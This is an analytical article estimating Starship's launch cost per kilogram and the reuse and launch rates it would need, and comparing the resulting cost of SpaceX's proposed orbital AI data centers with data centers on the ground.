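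Thirty launches could take up much of Starship's capacity in 2027 and 2028, though they would hardly matter in a year with thousands. Some space policy experts worry that SpaceX's interest in AI will delay the Moon landing, but NASA's contract could just as easily delay AI1.

### SpaceX's forecasts and the Falcon 9 record

SpaceX's forecasts of how often Starship would fly have been much too high so far. In November 2024, Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said she would not be surprised by 400 Starship launches in the next four years. Two years later, SpaceX had made ten of those launches. Scientific American reports that SpaceX's current schedule for a Moon landing in September 2028 would require a launch every four and a half hours by that year, or nearly 2,000 annually.

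| Year | Falcon launches | Starship launches |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 96 | 2 |
| 2024 | 134 | 4 |
| 2025 | 165 | 5 |
| 2026 | 40 by the end of March | 4 by the end of November |

(The Falcon figures are the company totals in the S-1 minus the Starship flights on NextLiftoff's list.)

The number of Starship launches per year has barely changed since 2024. That count slightly understates how often Starship can fly, because SpaceX spent the seven months before Flight 12 switching to V3. Since then the gaps between flights have been 63, 66 and 46 days, and the next is due to be 33. At one launch every 33 days, SpaceX would launch Starship 11 times in 2027. But SpaceX is already designing a version with twice the payload, and switching to it could cause another long break.

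Falcon 9's record is the best reason to take SpaceX's plans seriously. The rocket first flew in 2010, and for years SpaceX launched it less often than promised. SpaceX first reflew a booster in 2017, when it launched 18 times. In 2025 it launched 165 times, a rate Sowers said people in the industry had "only dreamed of." SpaceX did this while building a new upper stage for every flight. If it can reuse both Starship's booster and its upper stage, Ship, factory output will limit Starship less than it limited Falcon 9. SpaceX also has the same advantage it had with Starlink, a nearly unlimited supply of its own satellites to launch.

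Even so, matching Falcon's growth would leave Starship far below 10,000 launches a year. Falcon's launch rate grew about ninefold in the eight years after its first reflight. The same growth from five launches in 2026 would give Starship about 45 in 2034. Falcon grew fastest during that period in 2022, when launches roughly doubled from 31 to 61. If Starship doubled its launches every year, it would pass 10,000 in 2037. To reach 10,000 by 2029, it would need to increase launches more than twelvefold each year for three years.

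## What a Starship launch costs per kilogram

Each kilogram that Starship V3 has put into orbit so far has probably cost SpaceX around $1,900 in rockets, propellant and launch operations. This excludes the development program, which costs about $3 billion a year. If SpaceX flew each stage 20 times and carried 100 tonnes on every flight, the same costs would fall to roughly $200 per kilogram, still about twice Musk's target.

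Outsiders can only estimate these costs, because SpaceX hasn't published what it spends to build a booster or a Ship.

### Cost, price and target

The cost of a launch is what SpaceX spends on it, the price is what a customer pays, and a target is what SpaceX hopes a launch will cost one day. News stories often put all three on one chart. Brown (2026) warns in *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000 in the Space Shuttle* that the usual figures for the Shuttle, Falcon 9 and Starship measure different things.

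For AI1, SpaceX's own cost per launch matters more than the price it charges customers, because it will launch its own satellites. According to the S-1, SpaceX already adds the cost of each Starlink launch to the book value of the satellites and records no revenue for the launch.

The best-known figure, $2,700 per kilogram for Falcon 9, is a price, not SpaceX's own cost. SpaceX takes it from a 2018 NASA paper and applies it to the first Falcon 9, which flew in 2010. The figure comes from dividing a price of about $61 million by 22.8 tonnes, as the website Live in the Future does, so it can't be right for the 2010 rocket, which could lift less than half that much. Today's Falcon 9 can lift 22.8 tonnes, but only if SpaceX discards the booster, and the advertised price was for a flight on which SpaceX recovers it. The S-1's $1,400 for Falcon Heavy also combines the payload of an expendable rocket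 with the price of a flight on which SpaceX recovers boosters. At the $150 million that Live in the Future lists for a fully expendable Falcon Heavy, the figure is about $2,350.

Customers pay far more per kilogram because they rarely fill the rocket. SpaceX's launch services brought in about $2.6 billion in 2025. Excluding NASA's space station missions, which SpaceX counts separately, that is about $68 million per customer launch, close to the $67 million that the investor Tunguz uses. The average customer launch carried only about 7 tonnes, so customers paid around $9,000 per kilogram. Many customers needed higher orbits, to which Falcon 9 can carry less.

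SpaceX's own cost for a Falcon 9 launch is much lower. *Launch Cost per Kilogram to LEO*, an online compilation and not a strong source, puts the cost of one more launch at about $11 million, including $7 million for the upper stage, which SpaceX loses on each launch. At Falcon 9's average load of 13 tonnes, that is about $850 per kilogram. The S-1 gives a rough ceiling of $31 million per customer launch, based on the $1.35 billion that SpaceX's Space segment spent on delivering its services in 2025. That spending also covered Dragon capsules and government contract work.

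SpaceX has kept most of the savings from reuse. In 2025 its average price per customer launch stayed about the same, while greater reuse cut the segment's depreciation by $240 million. Starmind would therefore benefit from a cheap Starship long before anyone else.

SpaceX has no public price list for Starship, and as of June it had classified every Starship launch as internal. Live in the Future uses a price of $90 million per launch, or $900 per kilogram at 100 tonnes, but the source of that price is unclear.

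The targets are lower still, and they don't agree with each other:

- In the S-1, SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99 percent from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram. That means $185 or less.
- Musk told investors at the Baron Capital conference in New York in November 2026 that full reuse should bring the cost below $100, according to Life.ru's *Маск назвал стоимость доставки груза на орбиту в будущем* (2026).
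- Live in the Future attributes to Musk a target of $10 million per launch, which is $100 per kilogram at 100 tonnes.
- The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* gives the target as $10 to $100.

Outside forecasts often repeat these targets. SatNews' *Projected Starship Cost Collapse Redefines Low Earth Orbit Infrastructure Economics* (2026) reports an investment bank's projection of a fall from $2,700 per kilogram toward $100. This exaggerates the improvement because it compares the price customers pay with the cost SpaceX hopes to reach. SpaceX's own starting cost is closer to $850 per kilogram.

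### The formula and three cases

The cost per kilogram depends on what SpaceX spends on each flight and how much the flight delivers:

cost per kilogram = (booster cost ÷ its flights + Ship cost ÷ its flights + propellant + refurbishment + operations + share of fixed costs) ÷ kilograms delivered

The table below leaves out fixed costs, which depend on how often Starship flies. Its inputs are all estimates:

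- **Building the rocket:** $90 million, from *Launch Cost per Kilogram to LEO*. The booster has 33 of the 39 engines, so the table assigns it $60 million and Ship $30 million.
- **Refurbishment:** 10 percent of the cost of building each reused stage. *The Cost-to-Orbit Collapse*, another online analysis, reports roughly that share for Falcon 9's boosters.
- **Propellant:** $2 million, a cautious figure for 5,200 tonnes of methane and oxygen at industrial prices.
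- **Operations:** $5 million for launch crews, transport and the pad. This is a guess, about twice what seems to be left over for such things in the Falcon 9 estimate.
- **Flights per reused stage:** 20.

| Millions of dollars per launch | Both stages lost | Booster reused, Ship lost | Both stages reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Ship | 30 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Refurbishment | 0 | 6 | 9 |
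| Propellant | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Operations | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **97** | **46** | **20.5** |
| Per kilogram at 100 tonnes | $970 | $460 | $205 |
| Per kilogram at 52 tonnes | $1,870 | $880 | $390 |

When SpaceX loses both stages, the booster is the largest cost. The total is close to an independent estimate by Tim Farrar, a satellite market analyst, who told clients in May 2026 that without reuse a launch might cost as much as $100 million. *Starship's path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX's S-1* (2026) quotes Farrar's conclusion that the cost "may not be much lower than Falcon 9." (An expendable Starship could carry more than 100 tonnes, so $970 is somewhat pessimistic.)

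Reusing the booster halves the cost of a launch, and Ship then accounts for two-thirds of the remaining cost. Falcon 9 is similar today, since its booster is cheap to fly but its expensive upper stage burns up after each launch.

With both stages reused, refurbishment becomes the largest cost of a launch. Doubling the stages' lives from 20 flights to 40 would save only about $2 million per launch, and even if they lasted forever, a launch would still cost $16 million. To reach Musk's $10 million, SpaceX would have to cut refurbishment to about 1 percent of the cost of building the rocket and halve the cost of operations.

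Some published figures are much lower than $205. *Launch Cost per Kilogram to LEO* gives $33 per kilogram after 20 flights and $19 after 50. Both figures are based on a cost of only $2 million for each extra flight, barely more than the cost of the propellant, and apparently on a payload of about 200 tonnes, twice what SpaceX designed V3 to carry. PitchBook, a financial data company, estimates in its *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026) that full reuse could cut SpaceX's internal launch costs by about 80 percent at scale. An 80 percent cut from Falcon 9's $850 per kilogram would leave $170, which is much closer to the $205 in the table.

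### Why the launch rate matters so much

SpaceX has to pay for its engineers, factories and launch sites whether or not Starship flies. At a low launch rate, these fixed costs are much larger than everything in the table above.

Suppose they came to $3 billion a year, about what SpaceX spent on Starship research and development in 2025. The table shows that sum spread over full 100-tonne loads.

| Launches a year | Fixed costs per kilogram | Total per kilogram, both stages reused |
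|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3,000 | $3,205 |
| 25 | $1,200 | $1,405 |
| 100 | $300 | $505 |
| 1,000 | $30 | $235 |
| 10,000 | $3 | $208 |

At about 146 launches a year, fixed costs would equal all other costs combined. SpaceX could make 145 launches a year with its present limit in Texas and both Florida sites in full use. Until it can launch more often than that, flying more would lower the cost per kilogram more than making each flight cheaper would.

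Reuse affects both the cost of Ships and the number of launches that share the fixed costs. If SpaceX lost every Ship, it could launch only as often as it could build new ones, as Farrar also notes. At the recent pace of about five Ships a year, $3 billion in fixed costs would add $6,000 per kilogram, far more than the per-kilogram cost of the Ships themselves.

The $3 billion is only a rough stand-in. SpaceX's research spending includes the test rockets, so adding it to the cost of hardware counts some hardware twice. But it leaves out most spending on new launch sites. The Space segment invested another $3.8 billion in buildings and equipment in 2025, and Starship's launch sites accounted for most of the increase from the year before. Spread over 20 years, the $100 billion for the Louisiana spaceport is $5 billion a year, which would add $5 per kilogram at 10,000 launches a year but $500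 at 100.

SpaceX's spending on Starship research and development rose from $1.8 billion in 2024 to $3.0 billion in 2025, and was $930 million in the first quarter of 2026. Altogether, the company has invested more than $15 billion in the rocket. That money is already spent, so it shouldn't affect a decision about whether to launch AI1, but investors will still want it back. Spread over the first million tonnes that Starship carries, $15 billion is $15 per kilogram. Over the first 10,000 tonnes, it is $1,500 per kilogram.

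### Will Starship turn out like the Space Shuttle or Falcon 9?

The Space Shuttle is the main reason to doubt that reuse will make Starship cheap. NASA expected each flight to cost about $10 million in early-1970s dollars, but the program's average was about $1.5 billion, or $54,500 per kilogram with a full payload bay. *Starship's real test may begin after launch* (Galinger, 2026) uses that per-kilogram figure to show how far Falcon 9 brought costs down. *The $1.8 Trillion Question* (Sathiaseelan, 2026) likewise credits reusable rockets with a roughly twentyfold drop in the "advertised" cost of reaching orbit. The drop is about sevenfold if measured instead from SpaceX's historical average of $18,500 per kilogram.

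The Space Shuttle did badly on refurbishment and launch rate, the two things that matter most for a fully reusable rocket. Technicians spent months on each orbiter between flights, inspecting the engines and more than 20,000 heat-shield tiles, most of them uniquely shaped. NASA had planned for dozens of launches a year but never managed more than nine. The orbiter Discovery flew 39 times, more than any Falcon 9 booster, but flying each orbiter many times couldn't make up for these problems.

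Falcon 9, however, is the best evidence that reusing boosters saves money. By the end of March 2026, SpaceX had reflown one booster 34 times, and 157 of its 165 Falcon launches in 2025 used a booster that had flown before. The drop in depreciation suggests that the savings are real.

That record is good evidence for Super Heavy but weak evidence for Ship. A Falcon 9 booster separates at a little over 2 kilometers a second, while Ship comes back at nearly 8 and has to shed more than ten times as much energy per kilogram. Ship is much more like the Shuttle in this respect. SpaceX lists a heat shield that can survive repeated reentries among the problems it still has to solve.

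Early signs from the heat shield are encouraging. Only one of about 18,000 tiles failed on the Ship that the tower caught in November, according to a video description reposted in *Musk Just Revealed Starship V4, and It Changes Everything* (SunkenCiv, 2026). This is a weak source, and a tile can need replacing without having failed. If SpaceX refurbished a $30 million Ship for 10 percent of its cost and spent all of that on tiles, it would have about $170 per tile per flight. At 1 percent, roughly what Musk's target requires, it would have $17. That wouldn't pay a technician to look closely at each tile, so SpaceX would need cameras and software to do most of the inspection.

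SpaceX also has a fallback that NASA lacked. An orbiter cost billions of dollars, so NASA had to repair it at almost any price. If refurbishing a Ship turned out to cost more than about $30 million, SpaceX could build a new one instead. The cost would then be about $460 per kilogram before fixed costs, which is disappointing but nothing like the Shuttle. It would hurt Starmind more than Starlink, because SpaceX says in the S-1 that AI satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling." (The next section looks at how cheap launch would have to be.)

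A Starship launch costs nearly the same whatever it carries, so half a load would nearly double the cost per kilogram. Critics often object that Starship will fly half empty, and Galinger argues that its impact will depend partly on how well the industry can use so much capacity. Unused capacity is a serious problem for a company that depends on outside customers, but SpaceX builds its own satellites and already fills gaps in Falcon 9's schedule with Starlinks.

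AI1's orbit is the more likely cause of light loads. If Starship can lift only 60 tonnes to that orbit, the cost per kilogram with both stages reused rises from $205 to about $340, even if every launch carries the full 60 tonnes.

### What the flights so far suggest

SpaceX has not yet reflown any part of a V3, so each launch so far has cost as much as one that loses both stages. At $97 million per launch, the 43 to 65 tonnes that Flights 14 and 15 each probably carried cost about $1,500 to $2,300 per kilogram to launch. That is probably still more than the roughly $850 per kilogram that Falcon 9 costs SpaceX, but it is already in the same range as Falcon 9's advertised price.

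Including development spending makes the cost per kilogram much higher. If SpaceX kept spending at its first-quarter rate, it would spend about $3.7 billion on Starship research and development in 2026. Dividing that by the roughly 104 tonnes that Flights 14 and 15 delivered gives about $36,000 per kilogram, about twice the historical average that SpaceX wants to cut by 99 percent. This figure is a poor guide to future costs, since most of the money went into designing and testing the rocket, but it shows how far the launch rate has to rise.

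Catching a Ship made low launch costs more plausible but has not yet reduced costs. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX catching Starship resets the cost floor for every rival launch provider* (2026) overstates the effect, because a caught Ship saves money only when it flies again. The savings also depend on reliability. If both stages survived at the boosters' current catch rate of three in five, a launch would cost about $52 million, more than the $46 million it would cost to reuse a booster 20 times and throw away every Ship.

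The most useful number would be what SpaceX spends to prepare a caught Ship to fly again, but the company's accounts may never show it. SpaceX has been recording most Starship costs as research. It says in the S-1 that this will change once Starship starts delivering payloads to orbit, which it began doing in September. SpaceX will then generally spread the cost of the rockets over several years and charge it to whichever part of the company owns the payload. The cost of launching AI1 would therefore be combined with the cost of chips and data centers in the AI segment's expenses.

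## How cheap launch must be to compete with data centers on the ground

If SpaceX can reuse both stages of Starship many times, launching a gigawatt of AI1 satellites would cost it about $3 billion. That is much less than the chips, which cost tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt wherever they run. Published estimates of the launch cost at which orbital data centers could compete with those on the ground range from $50 to $250 per kilogram, roughly what full reuse might achieve. The satellites would also have to be cheap to build, and their chips would have to stay busy for years without repair.

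### From dollars per kilogram to dollars per gigawatt

Dividing the cost per kilogram by the satellite's specific power gives the launch cost of each kilowatt of computing:

launch cost per kilowatt = cost per kilogram ÷ kilowatts per kilogram

Based on AI1's figures, the satellites weigh 14.3 to 17.9 kilograms per kilowatt of average computing power. Every $100 per kilogram in launch costs therefore adds $1.4 to $1.8 billion per gigawatt.

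| Launch cost per kilogram | Where the figure comes from | Launch cost per gigawatt | Per year over a five-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Musk's target | $1.4 to $1.8 billion | $0.3 to $0.4 billion |
| $200 | About what a launch costs if both stages fly 20 times | $2.9 to $3.6 billion | $0.6 to $0.7 billion |
| $460 | Booster reused, Ship lost | $6.6 to $8.2 billion | $1.3 to $1.6 billion |
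| $1,870 | Estimate for the V3 flights so far | $27 to $33 billion | $5.3 to $6.7 billion |
| $2,700 | Falcon 9's advertised price | $39 to $48 billion | $7.7 to $9.6 billion |

These figures leave out Starship's fixed costs, and the $200 and $460 rows are based on full 100-tonne loads. If each launch carried only 60 tonnes and both stages were reused, launching a gigawatt would cost $4.9 to $6.1 billion.

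### What launch would replace

A data center on the ground needs the same chips as the satellites, so SpaceX can save money only on everything else. In orbit, the launch and the rest of the satellite replace the power supply, cooling, buildings, land and electricity.

Estimates of those ground costs vary widely. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), by a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses $10 to $40 billion per gigawatt for construction, excluding chips. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) lists $14 to $18 billion for electrical equipment, $5 to $10 billion for cooling, and $7 to $12 billion for land and construction.

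SpaceX seems to build for much less. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the S-1 put the first two clusters at Colossus II, one of the company's ground data centers, at $2.7 million per megawatt. That is $2.7 billion per gigawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. The figure must leave out the chips, because at that rate a 300-megawatt site would cost only $0.8 billion, far too little to fill it with Nvidia processors. It may also leave out some of the power supply. Even so, at $200 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt of Starmind would cost SpaceX more than building the shell of a data center on the ground, and the building would last several times as long as the satellites.

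The ground site does have to pay for electricity. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for satellites carrying its own AI chips. The paper puts the electricity bill in the United States at $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year, or about $0.6 billion to $3 billion a year for a gigawatt. Spread over five years, AI1's launch cost would match the cheapest of that power at a launch price of $160 to $200 per kilogram, and the most expensive at $840 to $1,050.

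### Launch against the power bill

The best-known threshold, $200 per kilogram, comes from the Suncatcher paper. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took a current Starlink satellite, with a mass of 575 kilograms and an estimated 28 kilowatts of solar power, and spread its launch cost over five years. They calculated a launch cost of about $810 per kilowatt per year at $200 per kilogram, which is within the range of electricity costs on the ground, and $14,700 at $3,600 per kilogram, their figure for Falcon 9.

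At $200, launch would cost about as much as electricity, but the paper's comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites, including their solar panels, as well as the chips and ground buildings. The paper states that it is not a full economic analysis. News reports often go further and treat $200 as the point at which orbital data centers become economical. Michigan Public (2026), for example, wrote that Google believes launch must get that cheap before they "begin to make sense."

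*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, does include the panels. It gives two thresholds for the price of launch because it compares solar power in orbit with two alternatives on the ground. A data center that can't get a grid connection might build its own solar farm, with batteries or gas generators for the night. Solar power in orbit becomes cheaper than that when launch costs about $250 per kilogram. It becomes cheaper than any power on the ground at about $50 per kilogram, when it would cost $25 to $45 per megawatt-hour.

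Both thresholds cover only power. For the whole data center, Forethought's break-even is about $100 per kilogram.

### The whole data center, with and without chips

Forethought compared the cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years, with the same $25.6 billion of computing hardware in every case. It spread the cost of ground buildings and power plants over 20 years and wrote off the satellites after five. The cheapest ground option, with its own solar and gas power, came to $36.8 billion. Orbit came to $48.2 billion at $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. (The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter hardware, so the rocket doesn't deserve all the credit.)

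At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, orbit costs 31 percent more than the ground if the chips are included. Without the chips, orbit costs about twice as much, at $22.6 billion compared with $11.2 billion. Much of the disagreement between published estimates comes from whether they include the chips.

Many articles cite an online calculator by Andrew McCalip, a space engineer, that leaves out the cost of chips. In its baseline case, a gigawatt in orbit costs $42.4 billion, almost three times as much as on the ground (Fernholz, 2026, *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*). A short summary, *orbital ai data centers face 18x cost reduction challenge* (2026), gives the ground figure as $14 billion, which is less than a gigawatt of chips would cost. Adding Forethought's chip cost of $25.6 billion to both figures would reduce the ratio from 3 to about 1.7.

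*Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap*, by the analyst firm Futurum, also leaves out chips in its figures of $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, or $75 billion and $17 billion per gigawatt. It suggests that the target is getting easier to hit because Nvidia's guidance for its next systems points toward $100 per watt on the ground. But that $100 seems to be for a complete data center, chips included, and an orbital data center would need the same chips. More expensive chips make the orbital premium smaller as a percentage, but they don't make satellites cheaper.

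The highest estimate comes from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Its *Orbital Data Centres Cost Three Times More Than Terrestrial Alternatives* puts a gigawatt in orbit at $170 billion, with about 60 percent of that for launch and satellites. The total appears to include chips, since it leaves $68 billion for everything else. Wood Mackenzie says orbital costs would have to fall by 70 percent to match the ground, and that this depends on launch continuing to get cheaper at its historical rate. But its breakdown suggests that cheaper launch would not be enough, because even free launch and satellites would cut the total by only about 60 percent. The other equipment would have to become cheaper too, and a 70 percent cut in launch prices alone would fall far short of parity.

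Two estimates for a future with cheap launch are much closer to the ground cost. *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports Turyshev's latest result that orbit would still cost 19 to 29 percent more at launch prices of $100 per kilogram. Morgan Stanley expects SpaceX's orbital computing to cost slightly less than computing on the ground by 2031, at $6.50 per watt per year against $6.80, according to *摩根士丹利预估2031年SpaceX轨道AI算力每年每瓦6.5美元* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

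The gap is only 4 percent, well within the error of any five-year forecast. The ground figure is also for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which will be several generations old by 2031. Morgan Stanley is an interested party because it was one of the banks that managed SpaceX's share sale.

| Estimate | Orbit, per gigawatt | Ground, per gigawatt | Launch cost assumed | Includes chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
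| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | $0.8 billion a year (launch only) | $0.6 to $3 billion a year (electricity only) | $200 per kg | No |
| Forethought, middle case | $35 billion over 5 years | $37 to $43 billion over 5 years | $100 per kg | Yes |
| McCalip's calculator | $42 billion | $14 billion | Probably under $1,900 per kg | No |
| Futurum | $75 billion | $17 billion | Current prices | No |
| Wood Mackenzie | $170 billion | Just over $50 billion | Current prices | Apparently |
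| Turyshev, in Tomaswick | 19 to 29% above the ground | | $100 per kg | Yes |
| Morgan Stanley, in IT之家 | $6.5 billion a year | $6.8 billion a year | Forecast for 2031 | Yes |

Even excluding chips, estimates of the cost of building and launching a gigawatt of satellites range from about $9 billion in Forethought's middle case to about $100 billion from Wood Mackenzie. Differences in launch prices account for part of that range, and differences in satellite mass account for much of the rest.

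Shelbi's *Orbital Compute*, a summary on a personal blog, puts the mass of McCalip's satellites at about 22 million kilograms per gigawatt. The launch cost in the table follows from that mass. Even if the satellites cost nothing to build, $42.4 billion would cover their launch only at $1,900 per kilogram or less. AI1s would weigh 14 to 18 million kilograms per gigawatt. For satellites that light, Wood Mackenzie's $102 billion would work out to $5,700 to $7,100 per kilogram for launch and construction together, so the firm must be assuming something much heavier or much more expensive.

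Mass probably also explains why Forethought and Turyshev disagree about what happens at $100 per kilogram. Tomaswick says Turyshev's gigawatt would need 12,000 tonnes of replacement computers a year, with each computer replaced after four years. That comes to 48 kilograms per kilowatt for the computers alone, about three times what SpaceX says a complete AI1 will weigh per kilowatt. If SpaceX hits its mass target, much of Turyshev's 19 to 29 percent could disappear. That is far from certain, because nobody has published a measured mass for an AI1 yet.

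### What matters most once launch is cheap

Turyshev treats launching a satellite and building it as a single budget. Without the cost of ground links and operations, orbit breaks even when:

(launch cost per kilogram + build cost per kilogram) × kilograms per kilowatt = ground cost per kilowatt, without chips

At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, Turyshev's main case, this allows $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for launch and construction combined. AI1 is lighter per kilowatt, so its limit is $560 to $2,800 per kilogram. Once launch costs $200 per kilogram, most of that budget is left for building the satellite.

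SpaceX hasn't said what an AI1 will cost to build. Forethought's ground options cost $11 to $17 billion over five years, excluding chips. To match them with launch at $200 per kilogram, SpaceX would have to build each AI1 for roughly $0.9 to $1.7 million, also excluding chips. That budget has to cover the solar panels, radiator, laser links and thrusters. Cutting the launch cost to $100 per kilogram would raise the budget by only about $0.2 million per satellite.

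The next table compares launch cost with the other variables. It starts with an AI1 constellation that has a gigawatt of average computing power and is launched at $100 per kilogram. The satellites last five years and cost an assumed $500 per kilogram to build. Including $25.6 billion of chips, the total cost is about $35 billion, close to Forethought's middle case.

| Change from the starting point | Added cost over five years |
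|---|---|
| Launch costs $200 per kilogram | $1.6 billion |
| SpaceX has to send up 38% more non-chip hardware because it can't replace failed chips | $3.6 billion |
| Satellites cost $1,000 per kilogram to build | $8.0 billion |
| Satellites fail after four years, while ground chips last five | $8.8 billion |
| Satellites do 20% less useful work than the same chips on the ground | $8.8 billion |

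The amount of useful work the chips do matters most, closely followed by the cost of building the satellites. A chip that sits idle or fails early in orbit wastes the money spent on the chip and on its share of the satellite and launch. Losing a fifth of the constellation's output would cost more than five times as much as launching the constellation.

The 38 percent in the table is Forethought's estimate of the share of chips that would fail within five years, assuming about 9 percent fail each year. A cluster of 16,384 Nvidia chips at Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. Technicians can replace failed parts on the ground, but a chip that fails in orbit stays out of service, and the panels and radiator that served it go partly to waste. Forethought therefore adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips. This seems slightly too harsh, because the losses build up gradually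 and the average satellite would be missing only about a fifth of its chips. However, radiation could make chips fail faster in orbit than on the ground.

Satellite failures and outdated chips also raise the cost of computing in orbit. Turyshev calculates that if 10 percent of satellites fail each year, each year of computing costs 27 percent more than if none failed. If ground chips also improve by 20 percent a year, the increase is 93 percent. The second figure overstates the disadvantage of being in orbit, because chips on the ground become outdated just as quickly. The ground operator's advantage is being able to put new chips into an old building.

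A satellite with replaceable computers would have the same advantage. Turyshev's *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) assumes new chips every three to five years in a spacecraft that lasts 10 to 15. According to Tomaswick, replacing only the computers would cut the mass to launch by 43 percent but the cost of each calculation by just 10 percent, since the chips are most of the expense. Replacing only the AI processors would be worse, because the old memory and networking would limit the new processors' performance. SpaceX plans no repairs to AI1, which looks like the right choice for a satellite this light. Developing robots to swap server racks in orbit would be a large program in itself and would save only about 10 percent.

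How busy the chips are depends on the kind of work. Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and van Berkel cites measurements in which communication took 20 to 50 percent of the time even on the ground. Cables in a data center can link every rack to every other through layers of switches, while a satellite has four to six laser links to its neighbors. In van Berkel's model of 8,000 satellites, 89 links cross the middle of the network if the satellites fly in a flat grid, and 400 if they fly in a cube. A comparable ground network has at least 4,000. Van Berkel concludes that training the largest models in orbit is unlikely to be competitive.

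Inference, or answering users' requests, suits AI1 much better because one satellite can handle a request alone. SpaceX also says the satellites are for inference. But demand rises and falls over the day, so SpaceX would have to send each satellite requests from around the world to keep its chips busy.

### SpaceX's case

Musk said in March that computing in space might become cheaper than on the ground in "only two or three years," according to IBM. Forethought thinks three to five years is possible if Starship's development stays on track. SpaceX bases its argument on scarce power, fast deployment and its ownership of every step.

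SpaceX says in the S-1 that electricity generation in the United States was flat for about 15 years before 2023 and has since grown by less than 3 percent a year, while demand from AI has grown far faster. It adds that solar panels in space can produce more than five times as much energy per square meter as panels on the ground. Forethought estimates that they can produce three to five times as much as panels at a good ground site.

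Cheaper power is a weak argument for putting data centers in orbit. Industrial electricity in Texas costs about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly $700 a year for each kilowatt. Morgan Stanley's figure for a year of ground computing is $6,800, so even free electricity would save only about a tenth. Turyshev finds that with launch at $100 per kilogram, orbit would match the ground only if power on the ground cost around 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is more than the 21 cents or so that industrial users pay in California.

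The argument about delay is much stronger. Wood Mackenzie says a grid connection in the United States can take up to seven years and that buyers face long waits for gas turbines through 2030. Getting computing capacity sooner is worth a lot at present. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $45 billion over three years for Colossus 1, which Wood Mackenzie lists at 300 megawatts, so the price is $50 billion a year per gigawatt. At that price, running a gigawatt a year earlier would bring in more than the five-year cost of an orbital data center in any of Forethought's cases, and a premium of 20 or 30 percent would hardly matter.

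That only works if orbit is faster, and the best counterexample comes from SpaceX's own AI company. xAI opened a data center in Memphis in 122 days, as Forethought notes, and installed gas generators instead of waiting for the grid. No one has yet built an orbital data center. Chips could also be scarcer than power by the time Starship flies often enough. In that case, each chip SpaceX launched would be one it couldn't use on the ground, so the total amount of computing wouldn't grow. Today's rental prices also reflect a shortage that may end within a satellite's lifetime.

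SpaceX's other advantage is that it owns the rocket, the satellites, the communications network and an AI company that needs computing. It can launch its own satellites at cost, while a competitor has to pay SpaceX's price. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates that SpaceX's margin on launches is as high as 75 percent, which would make the price four times the cost. At that margin, if a launch cost SpaceX $200 per kilogram, a rival with identical satellites would pay $800. The rival's launch bill would be $11 to $14 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $3 billion for SpaceX. Six Colors' *Are orbital data centers economically viable?* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica article by Eric Berger in which McCalip, whose calculator is often cited against orbital data centers, called the economics "really close" and said that owning both SpaceX and xAI is "not a terrible place to be."

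Owning Starship doesn't make the launches free for SpaceX. While Starships are scarce, each load of AI1s displaces Starlinks or a paying customer, and that lost income is part of Starmind's cost. SpaceX is also unusually good at building data centers on the ground. If Colossus II really cost $2.7 billion per gigawatt, SpaceX has less to gain from moving them to orbit than almost any of its competitors.

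### The critics' case

At about $1,870 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt of AI1s in 2026 would cost $27 to $33 billion, more than Forethought's figure for the chips inside them. IBM reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called orbital data centers "ridiculous," at least in the current landscape. That is hard to dispute for 2026, but SpaceX's plan depends on changing current conditions. Altman and Musk run competing AI companies, so neither is a neutral judge.

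The research firm Gartner went further, describing the excitement as "peak insanity" and saying practical uses won't arrive "for decades, if ever." That is hard to reconcile with the more detailed estimates. Turyshev is skeptical and assumes heavy satellites, yet still finds a gap of less than 30 percent if launch costs $100 per kilogram. Lighter satellites or a few years of expensive power could close that gap. Gartner could still be right if Starship never gets near $100.

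BCG, a consulting firm, takes a position between the two. It thinks large orbital data centers could be technically feasible within five to ten years but are unlikely to compete on cost, and it puts today's cost premium at 2.5 to 3 times. The main counterargument is that SpaceX's costs differ from the industry's, for the reasons above. This is plausible for launch, where SpaceX has a long record, but the company has no record with satellites that carry a full rack of AI chips.

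Some supporters understate the cost. Starcloud, a startup that wants to build orbital data centers, projects that the infrastructure will cost $5 billion per gigawatt once launch falls to about $500 per kilogram, according to Futurum. At that launch price, putting a gigawatt of AI1s into orbit would cost $7 to $9 billion, not including the satellites. Starcloud's projection requires hardware that provides well over 100 kilowatts per tonne, more than SpaceX hopes to achieve with its later satellites.

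Other critics point to SpaceX's spending. In the first quarter of 2026, it invested $7.7 billion in AI infrastructure and about $1 billion in its space business, and SpaceWar notes that the orbital program did not yet appear among its assets. This shows that SpaceX wasn't relying on orbit for its immediate needs, but it is weak evidence about the long run, since a company is unlikely to build satellites in bulk before it has a rocket to launch them. The S-1's warning that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability," which Reuters reported, is even weaker evidence because US securities law requires companies to list such risks.

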